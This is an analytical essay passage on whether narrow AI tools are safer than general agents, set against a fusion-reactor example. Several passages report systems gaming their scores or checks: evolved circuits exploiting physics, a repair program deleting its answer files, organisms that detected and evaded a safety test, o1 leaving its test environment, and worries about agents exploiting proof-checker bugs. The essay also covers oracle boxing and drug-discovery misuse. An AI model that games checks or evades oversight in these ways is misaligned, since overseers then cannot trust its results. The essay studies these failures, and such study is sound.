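*An evolved circuit, intrinsic in silicon, entwined with physics* (Thompson, 1996) describes a similar result on a reconfigurable chip. The task was to tell a tone of 1,000 cycles a second from one of 10,000, using 100 cells and no clock. The score was the difference between the circuit's average output voltages for the two tones. After 5,000 generations, which took two to three weeks, the best circuit looked perfect. Thompson then looked for cells that he could hold at a fixed value without making the circuit worse. Fixing some cells made it worse even though no wire led from them to the output, directly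 or indirectly. He suspected that these cells affected their neighbours through the power supply or electromagnetic fields.

Neither search needed a representation of a computer or a soldering iron. Each score came from a real voltage, so anything that changed the voltage could change the score. In the notation used earlier,

*I*(score; surroundings | design) > 0

For the plasma solver this quantity is zero, because its score depends only on the equation. The engineers would lose that protection if they let a search tune the magnets on the running reactor and scored each setting by a temperature sensor's reading. The search might then settle on a setting that disturbs the sensor.

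### Errors in the simulator

Bird and Layzell argue that a simulation could not in practice have produced the radio, because the simulation's programmers must decide in advance what can affect the circuit. Scoring designs only in simulation therefore prevents the search from exploiting anything in the physical laboratory, but it makes the search depend on the simulator's mistakes.

*The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune et al., 2018) collects first-hand accounts of such cases. In one from 1997, a search designing software to brake aircraft landing on a carrier almost immediately produced solutions that scored as nearly perfect. They applied a force so large that the number no longer fitted in the computer's memory and rolled over to zero, so the simulator recorded no strain on the aircraft or the pilot.

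In another case, physicists' search for low-energy arrangements of carbon atoms put all the atoms at the same point. The physicists corrected their model, and the next result broke a different physical law. A search for underground rock layers that would explain the echoes of controlled explosions also produced a high-scoring answer, but an expert said that nobody with even slight experience of such data could accept it. These results are harmless until people act on them without noticing the error, and people can't ask the search whether its answer makes physical sense.

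A search scored in software can also reach outside its domain. Researchers used a program to repair other programs, and scored each candidate by comparing its output with correct answers stored in files. One candidate deleted the files, after which it and all the others got perfect scores. In a student competition at the University of Texas in 1997, an evolved network won many games of five-in-a-row on an unlimited board by opening with a move extremely far away. Its opponents' programs tried to enlarge their boards to include the move, ran out of memory and crashed.

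simon claims that a game-playing network would need a model of its computer before it could tamper with anything. That fits the language models that tampered with chess games, which had information about the files they changed. But the five-in-a-row network needed no such model, only a move that crashed other programs and a score that counted the crash as a win.

A blind search can also get past a safety test. The biologist Charles Ofria was studying small self-copying programs and wanted to remove any mutant that copied itself faster than its parent. He tested each mutant separately, always with the same inputs. The programs evolved to stop copying when they received those inputs and to copy quickly the rest of the time. When he varied the inputs, the programs evolved to use their faster method only some of the time, so some passed by chance. He solved the problem by tracking how fast each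 line of descent copied itself in the main environment.

Lehman and colleagues chose their cases from 90 submissions because they were surprising, so the collection can't tell us how often such failures happen.

### Bostrom's argument against tool AI

In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2014) uses the evolved circuits to argue that tool AI may be less safe than it looks. He describes cases where people don't know how to solve a problem, so they specify what counts as success and have a program search for a solution. Once the search becomes powerful and general, he expects two problems. The solution may meet the criterion but be disastrous, even if the program only reports it and people carry it out. Or the program may plan how to run its search, and the best plan may begin with getting more computers and removing anyone who might interrupt.

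The circuits are good evidence for the first danger but much weaker evidence for the second, because blind search finds a series of changes far more easily when each one raises the score. Suppose one random change in 1,000 is useful. If ten such changes each raise the score, the search can find them one at a time in about 10,000 tries. If the score rises only when all ten are in place, it needs about 10<sup>30</sup> tries. Connecting an aerial could raise the score immediately, because even noise counted. Taking over a laboratory would require many steps that don't raise the score until all of them are complete.

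Bostrom accepts much of this. He writes that a program would probably need a model of the world at least as rich as a normal adult's even to conceive of a plan to take over. A lack of world knowledge therefore protects against the second danger but very little against the first, because what a search can exploit by luck depends on what can change its score.

He also says some circuits "sensed" whether an oscilloscope was monitoring them, which suggests they could detect an observer. Bird and Layzell report only that the oscilloscope provided a path for current.

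Bostrom concludes that if agent-like behaviour may emerge from a powerful search anyway, it could be better to build an agent deliberately, with goals that programmers can inspect. This is reasonable advice for the general systems he has in mind, but bad advice for the plasma solver, because it would give the solver a goal about the outside world that it doesn't have now.

### Medicines and poisons

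A tool can also work as its designers intended and still help someone do harm. Researchers at a drug-discovery company tried misusing their own software, a model that normally proposes medicines. *Dual use of artificial-intelligence-powered drug discovery* (Urbina, Lentzos and colleagues, 2022) reports that in under six hours the model proposed tens of thousands of molecules that it predicted to be toxic, including known chemical weapons and new molecules that it predicted to be even more toxic. A speaker from the company had described the experiment at an arms-control conference in 2021, according to *Assessing emerging technologies from an arms control perspective*.

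Nobody made or tested any of these molecules. *Drugging the Undruggable in Oncology*, a recent review, concludes that the study showed how easily someone could redirect such a model, but not that the new molecules are as poisonous as predicted. King's College London's *Artificial intelligence could be repurposed to create new biochemical weapons* (2022) called the study a "wake-up call" for the industry. But von Csefalvay (2022), in *A different shade of grey*, found the alarm unreasonable, since the world already has plenty of chemical weapons. He has a point, because anyone who wants to use a new poison still has to make and deliver it.

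Biology is more worrying because a pathogen can spread by itself. Carter and Butchello of the Nuclear Threat Initiative, a non-profit, give the example of a tool that predicts how deadly or infectious a new virus is. Vaccine developers need those predictions, but someone could use them to make a virus more dangerous. *The Age of AI in the Life Sciences* (2025), a report from the US National Academies, found that such tools could not yet predict disease and transmission well enough for someone to design a virus that could cause an epidemic.

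*Frontier AI Agents and Biological Tools* (2026), published by the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body set up by AI companies, reports that general-purpose agents based on language models can already choose and run several specialised biological tools. This may reduce the expertise a user needs. It also undermines part of the case for narrow tools, because even if a protein model contains no information about people, an agent that runs it can supply that information.

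### Who may use the tool?

The molecule generator could not refuse the request, and this is the most harmful consequence of lacking a world model. Such a tool may represent toxicity, which is a property of molecules that drug designers need to avoid, but it can't represent a murder. Developers could add a filter that blocks toxic molecules, but it would also block many cancer drugs, which work by poisoning cells. A system can't distinguish a poisoner from a cancer researcher without knowing something about the person asking.

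Bostrom mentions an oracle that refuses to answer when it predicts that answering would lead to a disaster. Scientist AI's guardrail works in much the same way. Both need a model of what people will do with the answer. A narrow tool has no such model, so someone else has to judge whether its answer is safe to give.

*A Framework for Managed Access to Biological AI Tools* (Carter and Butchello, 2026) proposes that developers check who uses their tools. It sorts tools into four levels of risk and would fully release only those at the lowest level. For the others, users would have to show a legitimate purpose, with stricter checks at higher levels. Developers could relax the checks somewhat for tools used through an online service, because they can monitor that use. Google DeepMind already lets anyone use a version of AlphaFold 3 online, but people can download the full model only if they show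 an academic or other non-commercial affiliation.

One way to limit misuse is to check who gets access to a tool instead of releasing the whole model, because users can remove a released model's safeguards and share it, and the developer can't take it back. *Censoring chemical data to mitigate dual use risk* proposes withholding some of the data that people would need to train a dangerous tool. Neither measure fully prevents misuse. The Frontier Model Forum warns that general AI systems may become able to approximate restricted tools from published research and open software, or help users restore abilities that developers had filtered out. Legitimate scientists at little-known institutions may also find it hard to pass access checks.

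### Is knowledge itself the danger?

Nielsen (2025) argues in *ASI existential risk* that the main danger from superintelligent AI is the power it will give people, whether or not the AI gets out of control. He writes that a deep understanding of nature brings dangers along with benefits. Quantum mechanics, for example, helped produce modern medicine and electronics, but also nuclear weapons. He fears that nature may contain a "recipe for ruin", a cheap and simple technology that could kill most people. An AI that speeds up science could find such a recipe centuries early, or find one that people would never have discovered.

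He thinks refusals wouldn't solve this because people disagree about which truths are too dangerous to reveal, and some will build systems without such limits. He cites work by the biologist Kevin Esvelt in which removing the safeguards from an openly released model cost only a few hundred dollars.

Nielsen is writing about superintelligence, but his argument doesn't depend on the AI having goals. A tool that made someone far better at designing viruses would worry him even if, like a calculator, it had no goals. If he is right, showing that a tool has no goals is not enough to show that it is safe.

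Nielsen thinks the best reply is that societies can control the equipment for making DNA, screen orders for dangerous sequences and use police and intelligence agencies, as they have done with earlier technologies, and that institutions have usually dealt with problems as they appeared. He answers that this works only if abilities improve slowly enough for institutions to adapt. He cites Admiral William Leahy, who assured President Truman that the atomic bomb would never go off, as an example of how badly experts can misjudge a sudden advance.

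The reply is stronger against narrow tools than against superintelligence, and some of Nielsen's own examples support it. At least two people have worked out plausible designs for homemade nuclear bombs, but as far as anyone knows, nobody has built one, perhaps because the material is hard to get. The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo had enough of the nerve agent sarin to kill more than four million people, by one historian's account, yet its attacks killed dozens. When scientists recognised the danger of mirror bacteria, hypothetical organisms that immune systems might not detect, many of those working to create them publicly stopped.

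A narrow tool usually supplies one step of a dangerous project, and each remaining step gives other people a chance to stop the project. Agents that can carry out several steps reduce those chances. A recipe that needed only common materials would also reduce them, though nobody knows whether one exists.

### Wrong answers that people trust

A goalless tool can also do harm by being wrong. Thompson's circuit is a small example with a clear cause. During the search, the chip stayed within five degrees of about 31°C, and the circuit made no errors across that range. When Thompson warmed the chip to 43°C with a light bulb, or cooled it to 23.5°C by opening the windows, the output was sometimes wrong. The design also scored about 7% worse on another part of the same chip. Thompson proposed running future searches on about ten chips at once, at different temperatures and supply voltages, so that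 a design could not depend on one set of conditions.

Nobody's safety depended on that circuit, but hospitals have relied on tools with similar weaknesses. In 2021 Andrew Wong and colleagues at the University of Michigan tested a program that hundreds of American hospitals used to warn of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Its maker, Epic, had developed it on records from three health systems. Epic said the program would score a patient with sepsis higher than a patient without it 76% to 83% of the time; guessing would do so 50% of the time. On 38,455 hospital stays in Michigan, the program did so 63% of the time. It raised alerts in 18% of stays but missed two thirds of the patients who had sepsis, and only about one alert in eight was correct. Epic and the researchers defined sepsis differently, which may explain part of the gap between their figures.

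A more accurate tool can do more harm if people check it less. Suppose a tool is wrong 5% of the time, and staff who check every answer catch nine errors in ten. Then 0.5% of its answers are uncaught errors. A better version is wrong only 1% of the time, so the staff check less carefully and catch only one error in ten. Now 0.9% of its answers are uncaught errors, nearly twice as many as before.

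A missing world model makes this worse only in some cases, because some warnings need only a domain model. The network that predicts when plasma will touch the reactor wall receives the magnetic field strength as an input, so the engineers could program it to raise an alarm whenever the field is stronger than any in its records. If the orbit-predicting network had received the star's mass as an input, a similar check might have warned its users that the star was unusual.

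Other warnings depend on facts outside the domain. The network can't alert the engineers that a technician has moved a sensor, or that the operators have stopped watching their other instruments because the network has been right for five years. A system that read the maintenance log and predicted how operators behave could warn about both, but it would then have a model of the operators.

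## How much useful work can narrow tools do, and will they stay narrow?

Limiting what a tool knows and what it can output can make it safer, but each limit also removes some of its uses. Arbital's *Zermelo-Fraenkel provability oracle* takes this trade-off to its extreme in a dialogue between Alice, who wants to build an AI that only answers questions, and Bob, who keeps finding dangers in her design.

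### From the Moon to a single bit

Alice starts by sealing the computer in a chamber on the Moon, with one radio link for its answers. She adds restrictions as Bob objects, and each one has a cost:

| Bob's objection | Alice's restriction | What the AI can no longer do |
|---|---|---|
| The AI could send radio signals by controlling the currents in its own chips | Run it inside three layers of simulation and tell it nothing about its hardware | Help to improve computers like its own |
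| It could manipulate whoever reads its answers | Tell it nothing about people | Advise on anything that involves people |
| It could learn about people from its own code | Allow answers of only a few bits | Supply a design or an explanation |
| It could choose answers that help a hostile AI later | Accept only proofs of theorems that people chose beforehand | Suggest anything |

Before the last step, Alice proposes using the few bits to ask which of two policies would better protect the world from dangerous AI. Bob replies that nobody could trust the answer, because an AI with bad goals could pick the policy that helps another such AI take over.

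In the final design, the AI writes its proof in the standard axioms of set theory, from which mathematicians can derive nearly all of mathematics. A checking program outputs 1 if the proof is valid and 0 if it isn't, and thermite then destroys the checker. Bob agrees this might work, but calls it "now useless".

Bob, speaking as a researcher at Yudkowsky's institute, says that most of the work there is thinking up theorems. He and his colleagues almost never know exactly which theorem they want to prove, so the box would have advanced their field by only a week or a month. Alice asks whether it could suggest theorems as well. Bob answers that this would give the AI many ways to influence how people design later AI systems, which is the danger she was trying to remove.

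"Useless" is too strong, though, because people can build a long answer by asking many yes-or-no questions, as a commenter on the page points out. Suppose the fusion engineers need settings for 1,000 switches that together satisfy a formula, and they know that a solution exists. They ask for a proof that some solution has the first switch on. If the box outputs 1, they set that switch to on, and otherwise to off. Keeping that setting, they ask about the second switch, and so on. After 1,000 questions they have a complete set of settings, which they can check against the formula themselves.

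People can trust a 1 whatever the AI's goals are, because the checker has confirmed the proof. A 0 is less informative, since the AI may have failed to find a proof or withheld one. If several solutions exist, an AI with its own goals could steer the engineers towards one of them by withholding proofs for the others. Apart from that problem, the box can do any work that people can specify exactly in advance, but the work Bob cares about can't be specified that way.

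### Does a tool have to save the world?

Bob judges the box by whether it could contribute to a pivotal act. The reasoning is that building a safe AI doesn't make anyone else's AI safe, so if other groups can soon build dangerous systems, somebody has to stop all of them. Bob's example is an AI that can build its own nanotechnology and use it to protect people from other AIs, at least for a while. He says an oracle only 0.01% safer than such a system wouldn't be worth the lost chance of success.

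This is also why Yudkowsky's 2021 promise to switch to theorem-proving applied only if a proof could save the world. An example with invented numbers shows why he sets the standard so high. If there is a 10% chance each year that someone builds an AI that causes a catastrophe, the chance of a catastrophe within 20 years is 88%. A tool that halves the yearly risk lowers this only to 64%, while a pivotal act that cuts the yearly risk to 0.1% lowers it to 2%.

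But by the same arithmetic, ten separate measures that each remove 30% of the remaining risk would bring the yearly figure down to about 0.28%, and the chance over 20 years to about 5.5%. Some of these measures might be tools, such as provers that remove security flaws from software. Bob would object that this is "contributing one more thingy to a big pool". That is a fair objection to a proposal that names only one measure and hopes for the other nine, but it doesn't show that enough measures can't be found.

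Someone also has to stop reckless developers, which a tool can't do but governments could. The researcher Andrew Critch argued in 2022 that a company planning to shut down its rivals' AI by force gives them reasons to distrust it and to race, and that people outside the company could pursue the same end by more legitimate means. On this view, narrow tools would be useful enough without performing a pivotal act, as long as they let societies give up more dangerous systems and still get most of what they want from AI.

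### What narrow tools have done

In 2020, DeepMind entered AlphaFold 2 in a contest to predict protein shapes that laboratories had measured but not yet published. The program's median error was 0.96 ångströms, less than the width of a carbon atom, and the next best team's was 2.8. DeepMind and its partners have since published predicted shapes for more than 200 million proteins, about a thousand times as many as laboratories had measured. Two of AlphaFold's developers, Demis Hassabis and John Jumper, shared half of the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry.

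Weather forecasting has changed almost as much. Remi Lam and colleagues at DeepMind reported in 2023 that their network GraphCast beat the leading conventional forecast on 90% of 1,380 measures. It makes a ten-day forecast in under a minute on one chip, whereas the conventional method needs a supercomputer. In February 2025, the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts began running a machine-learned model of its own alongside its physics-based one. Physics-based models are still needed, partly because GraphCast learned from 39 years of records that one of them had helped to reconstruct. Zhongwei Zhang and colleagues also found in 2025 that a conventional model predicted record-breaking heat, cold and wind better than the machine-learned models did. Like the orbit networks, the machine-learned models were weak outside their training data.

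Narrow tools have controlled real fusion plasmas. In 2022, Jonas Degrave and colleagues trained a network in a simulator and connected it to a Swiss fusion device, where it adjusted 19 magnetic coils 10,000 times a second. It held the plasma in several shapes and also held two separate plasmas at once. In 2024, researchers using an American device trained another network to predict one kind of instability up to 300 milliseconds ahead and steer the plasma away from it.

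In each of these successes, developers had either a large archive of past cases or a good simulator. They could score answers without knowing how people used them, and the answers were useful by themselves. Nobody has a comparable archive of finished fusion power plants, so an AI can't learn the reactor manager's job the same way.

A tool that does one step perfectly may also leave most of the project as slow as before. Suppose the fusion engineers would spend a tenth of their ten-year project on plasma calculations. A perfect, instant solver would save them one year. To finish in one year, they would need tools that do 90% of the work, including the parts that involve suppliers and permits. Narrow tools have done some of the most valuable scientific work of the past decade, but nobody has yet shown that they could replace a general system on a whole project.

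### What kind of system proved the theorems of 2026?

Formal proof should suit a narrow tool better than almost any other task, because the rules are exact and a program can check the answer. DeepMind's AlphaProof came close to being such a tool. In 2024 it solved three of the six problems at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students, and a separate geometry program solved a fourth. Together they scored 28 points out of 42, one short of a gold medal. But AlphaProof depended on a general model for its training data, since DeepMind used its language model Gemini to translate about a million problems from ordinary language into formal language.

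A year later, OpenAI reached gold-medal level with a language model that wrote its proofs in English. Sequoia Capital's *OpenAI's IMO Team on Why Models Are Finally Solving Elite-Level Math* describes the method as general-purpose reinforcement learning, without formal verification tools. Shein (2026) reports in *OpenAI's Model Solves 80-Year-Old Math Problem* that in May 2026 another of the company's general-purpose models disproved a conjecture of Paul Erdős about how many pairs of points can be the same distance apart.

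The larger results that followed came from general models working as agents. In August 2026, Anthropic described attempts on the Riemann hypothesis by an unreleased version of Claude. The hypothesis is that all of a certain function's zeros that matter for prime numbers lie on one line. Mathematicians had proved that at least 41.6% of them do, and Claude raised this to 67.2%. Its first 650 ideas failed. On the second attempt, it coordinated about 60 copies of itself for a day and a half. They ran 2,400 commands, wrote hundreds of short programs, checked one another's work and downloaded 54 papers to make sure the result was new.

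The staff member who gave Claude the task wasn't a mathematician and mostly sent messages such as "keep going", which seem to have helped. AlphaEvolve is a DeepMind system in which language models write programs and an automatic scorer keeps the best. According to Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (2026), mathematicians found that it also did better when they told it "You can do this", though they don't know why. On 67 problems, it slightly improved the best known answer to 23 and matched it on 36. Encouragement wouldn't help a prover that receives only formal statements, but these systems respond to it, which reflects how much they learned from human writing besides mathematics.

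In September, OpenAI solved the Navier–Stokes problem, which asks whether the equations for fluid flow can break down. It proved that they can, because a fluid that starts out smooth can reach unlimited speed in a finite time. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) says that about 10,000 agents running an internal model worked on the problem at once. They could run code and read a stored copy of the internet, and they sent one another 2.7 million messages. They found the proof 88 hours after the first agents started, and GPT-6 Astra then spent 17 hours writing and checking a version in Lean.

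Alpöge's proof of the Riemann hypothesis in November took more human effort than the hundreds of results OpenAI released in October. *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) summarises a report that the proof took months of expert guidance, whereas most of the OpenAI results came from a single prompt. One number theorist said the argument draws on most of the number theory of the last 50 years. The version written out for people ran to more than 250,000 pages.

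We have less evidence about the design of the system behind December's result on four-dimensional spheres. OpenAI proved that some spaces match the ordinary four-dimensional sphere continuously but not smoothly. GeekRadar's *OpenAI's four-dimensional Poincaré claim hinges on one sphere* (2026) reports that the company credits an unnamed internal model, which leaves open whether the model is a general one. The Lean proof covers one such sphere, while the accompanying papers construct infinitely many. The papers also contain a second proof by a different method. Morrison (2026), in *The smooth 4d Poincaré conjecture is apparently false!*, explains that this proof uses tools Morrison helped to invent, and invites readers to have their own AIs formalize it in Lean.

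Where developers have described their models, general models found the proofs and a narrow tool checked them. Some systems combine the two from the start. The Brief's *AI finally solves some math problems mathematicians couldn't* (2026) describes an agent in which a language model suggests steps and Lean accepts or rejects each one. The agent solved nine open problems posed by Erdős.

### What this means for narrow designs

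These results suggest that a STEM AI couldn't compete with general models at present. Claude improved the bound on the zeros by combining recent papers with one from 2000. Much of that achievement came from knowing the literature, which people wrote in ordinary language. Cost doesn't favour narrow designs either. Willison (2026) notes that OpenAI said solving each of ten long-standing problems cost under $2,000, though it didn't say how many attempts had failed.

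A narrow prover might also have been able to solve the Navier–Stokes problem. The agents that solved it wrote about 130 billion tokens, and as far as outsiders can tell, no one has put similar resources into a system trained only on formal mathematics. AI companies build general models because they can sell them for many purposes, and mathematics benefits as a result, so a narrow prover would need a sponsor who cared about keeping it narrow.

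The Riemann hypothesis also tests Bob's claim that a single bit is useless. Most mathematicians already believed the hypothesis, and to someone who was 99% sure, the news that it is true carried less than 0.02 bits of information. The news still had practical value, because mathematicians had worked out in hundreds of papers what would follow if the hypothesis were true, and those results now hold unconditionally. But Alice's box would have withheld the proof, and mathematicians most want the new ideas in it. Williams notes that they expect to spend months looking for those ideas.

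A general model could, however, do the work inside Alice's box. The final design's safety doesn't depend on the AI being ignorant of people, because a person sees only the checker's verdict on a theorem chosen beforehand. For tasks with exact answers, developers can therefore use either a system with little knowledge or a highly knowledgeable one whose output is tightly restricted. The mathematical results of 2026 make the second option much more powerful than before, provided that people are willing to accept such limited output.

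### Why tools might turn into agents

In *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* (2016), the writer Gwern Branwen predicted that agents would outcompete tools. Gwern argues that an AI limited to informing people will be less intelligent and less economically valuable than one that acts.

The economic half of the argument is that people are slow. In 2016 DeepMind built a system that recommended settings for the cooling equipment in Google's data centres, and operators applied them by hand. The operators found this took too much effort, so by 2018 Google let the system change the settings itself, within limits the operators had set. It cut the energy used for cooling by about 30% on average. A fusion controller that makes 10,000 adjustments a second couldn't wait for a person to approve each one.

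The other half concerns learning. An agent can choose which data to collect, which calculation to run next and when to stop. Suppose the fusion engineers want to find the magnet current at which their plasma becomes unstable, and there are 1,024 possible settings. An AI that chooses each test after seeing the last result can halve the range every time and find the setting in ten tests. Ten tests at random settings would typically leave it with a range of about 170 settings. An engineer could choose the tests instead, but only at human speed and only where the engineer can see which test is best.

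The mathematical agents of 2026 fit this half of the argument well. They decided which papers to read, which programs to write and which ideas to drop. But most of their ability came from earlier training on fixed data, and a skilled person could do a lot of useful work with the same model by choosing the calculations, without letting the model act.

Acting without human approval also doesn't require a model of the world. The cooling system and the fusion controller both act on their own, yet they deal only with pumps and temperatures in one case and coils and plasma in the other. Gwern's economic argument gives owners a reason to remove the person who approves the system's actions, but no reason to add a model of that person to the system.

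*Tools want to become agents* suggests another way the change could happen. Someone asks a tool for the best plan that uses only the resources they have. Those resources include the tool itself, which may be smarter and faster than anything else they own, so the best plan may be to put it in charge. This is a real possibility for a planner of the kind Karnofsky described, but the plasma solver has no way to recommend itself.

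*Aren't AIs just tools?*, a page that accompanies Yudkowsky and Soares's 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, makes the stronger claim that training an AI to be more effective makes it more driven, whether or not its developers want an agent. One of its examples is OpenAI's o1, which got out of its test environment to fix a broken test. But that is evidence about general models trained on many kinds of hard tasks. AlphaFold, a narrow tool, became much more accurate between 2018 and 2020 without showing any initiative. The page's claim that companies want agents because their customers do is better supported.

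### Drexler's many services

In *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), Drexler described a future in which people would use many AI services instead of a single general agent. Each service would have a limited task, a limited budget and an end point. One might design a part, another test the design and a third look for ways it could fail. The collection could do anything a general AI could, because some of the services would develop new ones. None of the services would need a long-term goal of its own.

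*Unfortunately, I think that tool AIs want to become agents* quotes Drexler saying that he assumes concerns about agents are important and isn't debating that. He wasn't claiming that agents are harmless or that nobody will build them. The paper argues that tools will probably be components of safe AI systems. It also argues that the ease of turning tools into agents is no special objection to them, since people could also turn a well-behaved general AI into a dangerous one.

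Recent mathematical work looks a little like Drexler's picture. In August 2026, a team of Claude agents began writing a proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean, and they finished in eleven days. Anthropic says people wrote none of the mathematics except the one-line statement of the goal. It also says the agents kept a map of how smaller theorems depended on each other and used it to decide what to prove next. Each agent had a bounded job, and other agents checked its statements.

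But the agents were all copies of one general model. A service that tests magnets in Drexler's system might have knowledge only of magnets, whereas an agent that proves a lemma about curves in Anthropic's system also has knowledge of people, computers and the company running it. Dividing the work this way makes each step easier to inspect and gives no agent a reason to pursue an outcome beyond its own step. But it doesn't provide the protection that simon saw in a chess network's lack of knowledge about the world.

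### When an agent uses a tool

General agents are now likely to start using most narrow tools. Suppose the fusion engineers connect a language model to their plasma solver, their email and their purchasing system, and ask it to get the reactor built. The solver works as before, but the agent has a model of the world that includes the planning officer, and it decides which calculations the solver runs and what to do with the results.

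The combination of agent and solver is therefore not harmless, even though the solver alone is. It may be more dangerous than the agent alone, because an agent with a good solver can carry out projects it would otherwise get wrong.

The tool's guarantee about its own answers can survive. A proof checker accepts or rejects a proof regardless of who wrote it or why, so mathematicians could accept the Riemann hypothesis within a day although no one had understood the argument. Sutherland (2026), in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, lists checks of all 175,187 parts of the proof, and one independent checker read the whole proof in under 28 minutes. Sutherland ran these checks with the help of Claude, the same AI that had helped to write the proof, but the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that dozens of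 people compiled the code for themselves and got the same result. They also converted the proof into plain data before checking it, so that no malicious code in the original could interfere.

The guarantee depends on the checker being correct. In *Riemann con leche* (2026), the programmer Joachim Breitner explains that AI models became very good at finding bugs in proof checkers that year, and some people worried that an agent would exploit such a bug to pass off a false proof as real. Breitner has never seen an agent try this unless somebody asked it to. He still built a checker, just in time for the Riemann hypothesis, that comes with a proof that it can't accept a false result as long as set theory is consistent.

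A guarantee also covers only what was checked, which may be less than people assume. Torres describes a paper by Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen, who found that the Lean proof of OpenAI's Navier–Stokes result doesn't correspond to the written proof published with it. The theorem is still true, because the Lean proof doesn't depend on the written one. But anyone who relies on a step in the written proof is relying on something that wasn't checked.

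Few tools can offer as much assurance as a proof checker. The engineers can check the plasma solver's answer against its equation. This protects them from an agent that reports a false solution, but not from one that solves the right equation and then lies to the planning officer about what the reactor will release. To guard against that lie, they have to restrict the agent or watch it.

### Keeping AI narrow by law

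If companies have commercial reasons to build general agents, narrow tools may stay narrow only where a law or contract requires it. Aguirre (2025), in *Keep the Future Human*, proposes such a law. Aguirre, a physicist who runs the non-profit Future of Life Institute, argues that the danger comes from combining three properties: autonomy, or acting independently; generality, or breadth of skills; and intelligence, or competence at mental tasks. An AI can be strong in one or two of them and remain a tool. Systems from the fusion example would compare roughly as follows:

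| System | Autonomy | Generality | Intelligence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plasma solver | Low | Low | High in its domain |
| Network that controls the magnets | High | Low | High in its domain |
| Language model that advises the engineers and waits | Low | High | High |
| Reactor manager | High | High | High |

Aguirre would hold developers of systems like the manager strictly liable, meaning they would pay for any harm even if they had been careful. Developers of more limited systems would get legal protection from strict liability. The most capable systems would also need extensive safety guarantees before anyone built them, while specialised ones would face lighter rules. Aguirre would also have governments set hard limits on the computing power anyone could use to train or run an AI.

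This would leave room for nearly every narrow tool that has succeeded so far. Aguirre is right not to restrict autonomy alone, since the magnet controller would be useless if a person had to approve each adjustment. The limit on computing power is blunter, because a cap that counts only calculations would also stop someone from training a very large weather model, however narrow.

Drawing the line between systems with two properties and systems with three would be harder. OpenAI's agents worked on the Navier–Stokes problem for days, with staff redirecting them and passing ideas between groups. Whether that counts as high autonomy depends on how much redirection a regulator requires. Generality is hard to measure too, because a company could sell Claude as a proof assistant and block every other use while the underlying model kept all its knowledge. O'Brien and colleagues' method of testing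 how quickly a model relearns a missing subject could help distinguish a narrow model from a general one sold as narrow.

Another approach is to ban particular abilities. In September 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act in the US Congress, but it has not become law. According to the magazine Reason, the bill would outlaw superintelligent AI and any system with certain "precursor" traits, and pause the development of advanced AI. Reason argued in November that the bill would criminalise AI that people already use. Casar has since made a narrower ban, on AI that builds better AI, a priority for the next Congress.

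How a ban of this kind defines a trait determines what it permits. If a trait were "outperforms experts at a scientific task", the ban would cover AlphaFold and the plasma solver. If it were "can deceive the people overseeing it", the ban would cover neither, but it might cover a language model that has never acted without permission. The narrower ban would allow AlphaFold and the plasma solver unless someone used them to design AI systems.

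Under either approach, a regulator who examined only the plasma solver would find nothing to restrict. The engineers could then connect it to a general agent in an afternoon, without changing the solver's code. Aguirre expects people to combine tools into larger systems that keep a person in charge, so a law based on his three properties would have to apply to the connected system and to whoever connected it.
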